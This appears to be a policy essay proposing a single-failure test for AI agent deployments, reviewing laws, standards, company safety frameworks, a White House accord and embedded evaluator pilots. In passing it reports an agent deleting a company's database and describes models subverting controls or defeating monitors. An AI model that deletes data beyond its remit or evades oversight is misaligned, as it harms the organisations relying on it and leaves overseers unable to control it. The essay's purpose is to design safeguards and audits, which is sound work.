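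Even then, the electricity operator's agent might fall outside the rules. For electricity supply, the Act's high-risk list covers AI intended as a "safety component", and the operator could argue that its agent is only a maintenance tool. An ordinary coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would probably not be high-risk. The Act classifies AI mainly by its intended purpose, whereas a single-failure analysis starts from what the AI can do with its access.

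Technical standards could fill some of these gaps without a new law, for example by defining components and requiring a test that disables each one. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish their work, and companies that follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, already has a section on redundancy and backup plans in its robustness guideline. By contrast, the compliance checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* covers whether a company has documented its system's error rates and tested it under difficult conditions. The electricity operator could probably answer yes to both without discovering its shared service account.

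### Rules for the developers of powerful models

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's separate duties for such models. Its safety chapter lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. Developers that sign it agree to use safeguards that hold up against attack and to leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin allows for errors in the risk estimate but doesn't ensure that a second safeguard exists.

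California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. These laws make it easier to see whether a developer follows its own plan, but the developer still chooses the safeguards and decides how independent they need to be.

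All three texts apply to companies that build powerful models. The electricity operator only uses one, and its most serious weaknesses came from how it set up accounts, servers and approvals. Its model supplier could comply fully with all three texts without anyone examining those arrangements.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which recommends that companies show a system can "fail safely" before deploying it. The framework also recommends assigning responsibility for switching off systems that behave unexpectedly. NIST began work on standards specifically for AI agents in early 2026.

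NIST's older catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is more specific. One control requires two people to authorise the deletion of backups, another requires a system to fail into a known state, and a third calls for diverse technologies so that one flaw does not affect everything. The first would stop an agent with one stolen key from deleting an organisation's backups. But the catalogue's standard packages for US federal agencies leave out the first and third controls, and include the second only for high-impact systems. So NIST has already written much of what a single-failure rule would need, but as separate options.

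The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires one such separation. When banks and other financial firms restore backups on their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source system. The rule would apply even if an AI agent caused the data loss.

Guidance written for agents is useful for finding failures but not for deciding whether a deployment passes. Neither Singapore's framework nor the advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners requires each safety function to survive any single failure.

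### What the companies promise

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a series of defences against misuse, each meant to catch attempts that got past the earlier ones. Anthropic also introduced two-person authorisation for access to its model weights, which protects one safety function against a single dishonest or careless employee. A February 2026 revision of the policy placed more emphasis on regular risk reports.

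The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives examples of how the company could argue that a possibly misaligned model is safe enough to use. One is that the surrounding system limits the model's actions enough to prevent severe harm. This is almost the same as applying the single-failure criterion to one component, the model. But it is only one of several arguments the company could make, and another relies on the model being well aligned.

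In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework suggested automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as an early safeguard against a model that might undermine human control. A research paper the company published that April went further and proposed two lines of defence, the second meant to prevent harm even if the model is misaligned. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't commit the company to passing a test.

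These policies give more weight to the possibility of a bad model than the laws do. They are weaker on other failures, such as those of the combiner, the update channel or an administrator who can change two safeguards at once. A company could follow all three policies without listing its components or checking what each shared cause of failure would disable.

OpenAI notes in a post on outside evaluations that an agent's performance depends on its environment and set-up as well as the model. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that assessments of frontier models increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its tool access and the software used to run the test. An analyst could start a component list from these disclosures, then add credentials, hosts, monitors and staff.

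### The White House accord

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord sets out four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
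2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that problems are fixed.

A company's internal tests, auditor and board committee resemble defence in depth, but these layers could easily fail together. If the tests miss a weakness, and the auditor and committee both rely on them, they will miss it too. An auditor who runs separate tests would be much more valuable than one who reviews the company's paperwork.

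The companies have now agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, they are due to set minimum internal standards for the controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

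The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord leaves open turning the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The minimum standards due in January are probably the best near-term opportunity to introduce a single-failure test, at least for the agents these companies use internally.

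### Who could carry out the test?

An outside tester would need a map of the deployment, a record of who holds which credentials, and permission to disable safeguards in a realistic copy of the system. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have some of this access.

Anthropic has given six METR staff employee-like access, including company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

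OpenAI has chosen a more limited arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The areas they will examine include internal deployment and whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

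| Evaluator | Access | Use for a single-failure test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | Could probably trace how safeguards depend on each other | Anthropic can redact findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed areas, for four months | Could show whether a model can defeat its monitors | Access may be too narrow for a firm conclusion |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On site, for six weeks | Could show whether alignment tests miss bad behaviour | Reviews the tests, not the whole deployment |

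OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's promise. The limits may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI has at least agreed to let Apollo explain these limits publicly.

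Broader access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions.

Gyges (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. The last point seems the strongest, because a bank supervisor has legal powers that don't depend on the bank's consent. Expelling METR after a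 critical report would hurt Anthropic's reputation, but METR can't order Anthropic to separate two accounts or take an agent offline.

All of these evaluators also work with AI developers, and none of the arrangements would send anyone to inspect the electricity operator. A rule covering deployments would therefore need other inspectors, perhaps the regulators who already check grids, hospitals or banks.

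### The case for a mandate

Supporters can argue that an inspector could apply the rule without settling how likely a catastrophe is. People who disagree about whether models are misaligned can still agree on the result of an inspection. This makes the rule easier to enforce than a probability target or a duty to be "as resilient as possible".

A pass-or-fail result also works fairly well when the details must stay secret. An auditor could publish which safety functions passed without revealing which server an attacker should target. METR's redacted findings were much harder to publish this way because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

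Finally, the companies that choose the safeguards don't bear all the harm when those safeguards fail. If the electricity operator saves money by putting rollback and the gateway on one server, its customers bear much of the risk. A mandate would also keep a company that takes precautions from losing business to a competitor that skips them.

### The case against a mandate

Critics can reply that companies would learn to meet the criterion only on paper. A company could buy a second monitor, show it as a separate box in the system diagram and never test whether it catches what the first one misses. Putting the burden of proof on the company and injecting faults into the system would make this harder, but only if inspectors understood the system well enough to challenge the diagram.

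There is also no settled way to divide an agent system into components, so two inspectors could reach opposite results on the same deployment. Agent software changes every few months, so a law with detailed definitions might soon be out of date. It would be better to put the general duty in law and the definitions in standards that a regulator can revise.

The burden on smaller companies is a serious objection. The computing for the electricity operator's tests might take only about five days, but someone would still have to build the test environment and interpret the results, and a start-up with ten employees may not have anyone who can. It also has little power to make a cloud provider explain its internal dependencies.

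Some of the best protections are cheap, though, such as a backup that the agent's credentials can't delete. Cloud and tool providers can also protect many small customers at once, as Railway did by delaying deletions, so it would make sense to give them part of the duty.

The case for a mandate seems good for a narrow group of dangerous deployments but poor for agents in general. The unresolved definitions are a reason to start with a few clear safety functions, such as preventing unauthorised deletion, rather than every kind of harm an agent might cause.

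### Which deployments should a rule cover?

A proportionate rule should depend on how much harm the deployment could do if its safeguards failed. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* takes a related approach, as *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* offers criteria for adjusting human oversight, robustness and security to different risks. For agents, the rule could apply when a deployment has enough access to do any of the following:

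- kill or seriously injure people;
- cut off electricity, water, payments or another essential service to many people;
- permanently destroy or expose sensitive records about many people;
- change or disable the safeguards on powerful AI models.

A regulator would have to decide how many people count as "many". California's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident, would probably be too high. A regional power cut could do a great deal of harm without reaching it.

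A company's size and the computing power used to train its model are poor substitutes for this test. A small contractor with access to a water system can cause more harm than a large company whose agents only draft emails. Small companies could still have less paperwork and use ready-made designs that an inspector has already approved.

The rule should exempt agents that can only read public information, write drafts or work in an isolated test environment. It could also exempt an agent that prepares changes for engineers to review and install, provided they really review them. A company that found the requirement too expensive could then avoid it by giving its agent less access, which would often be the safest choice anyway.
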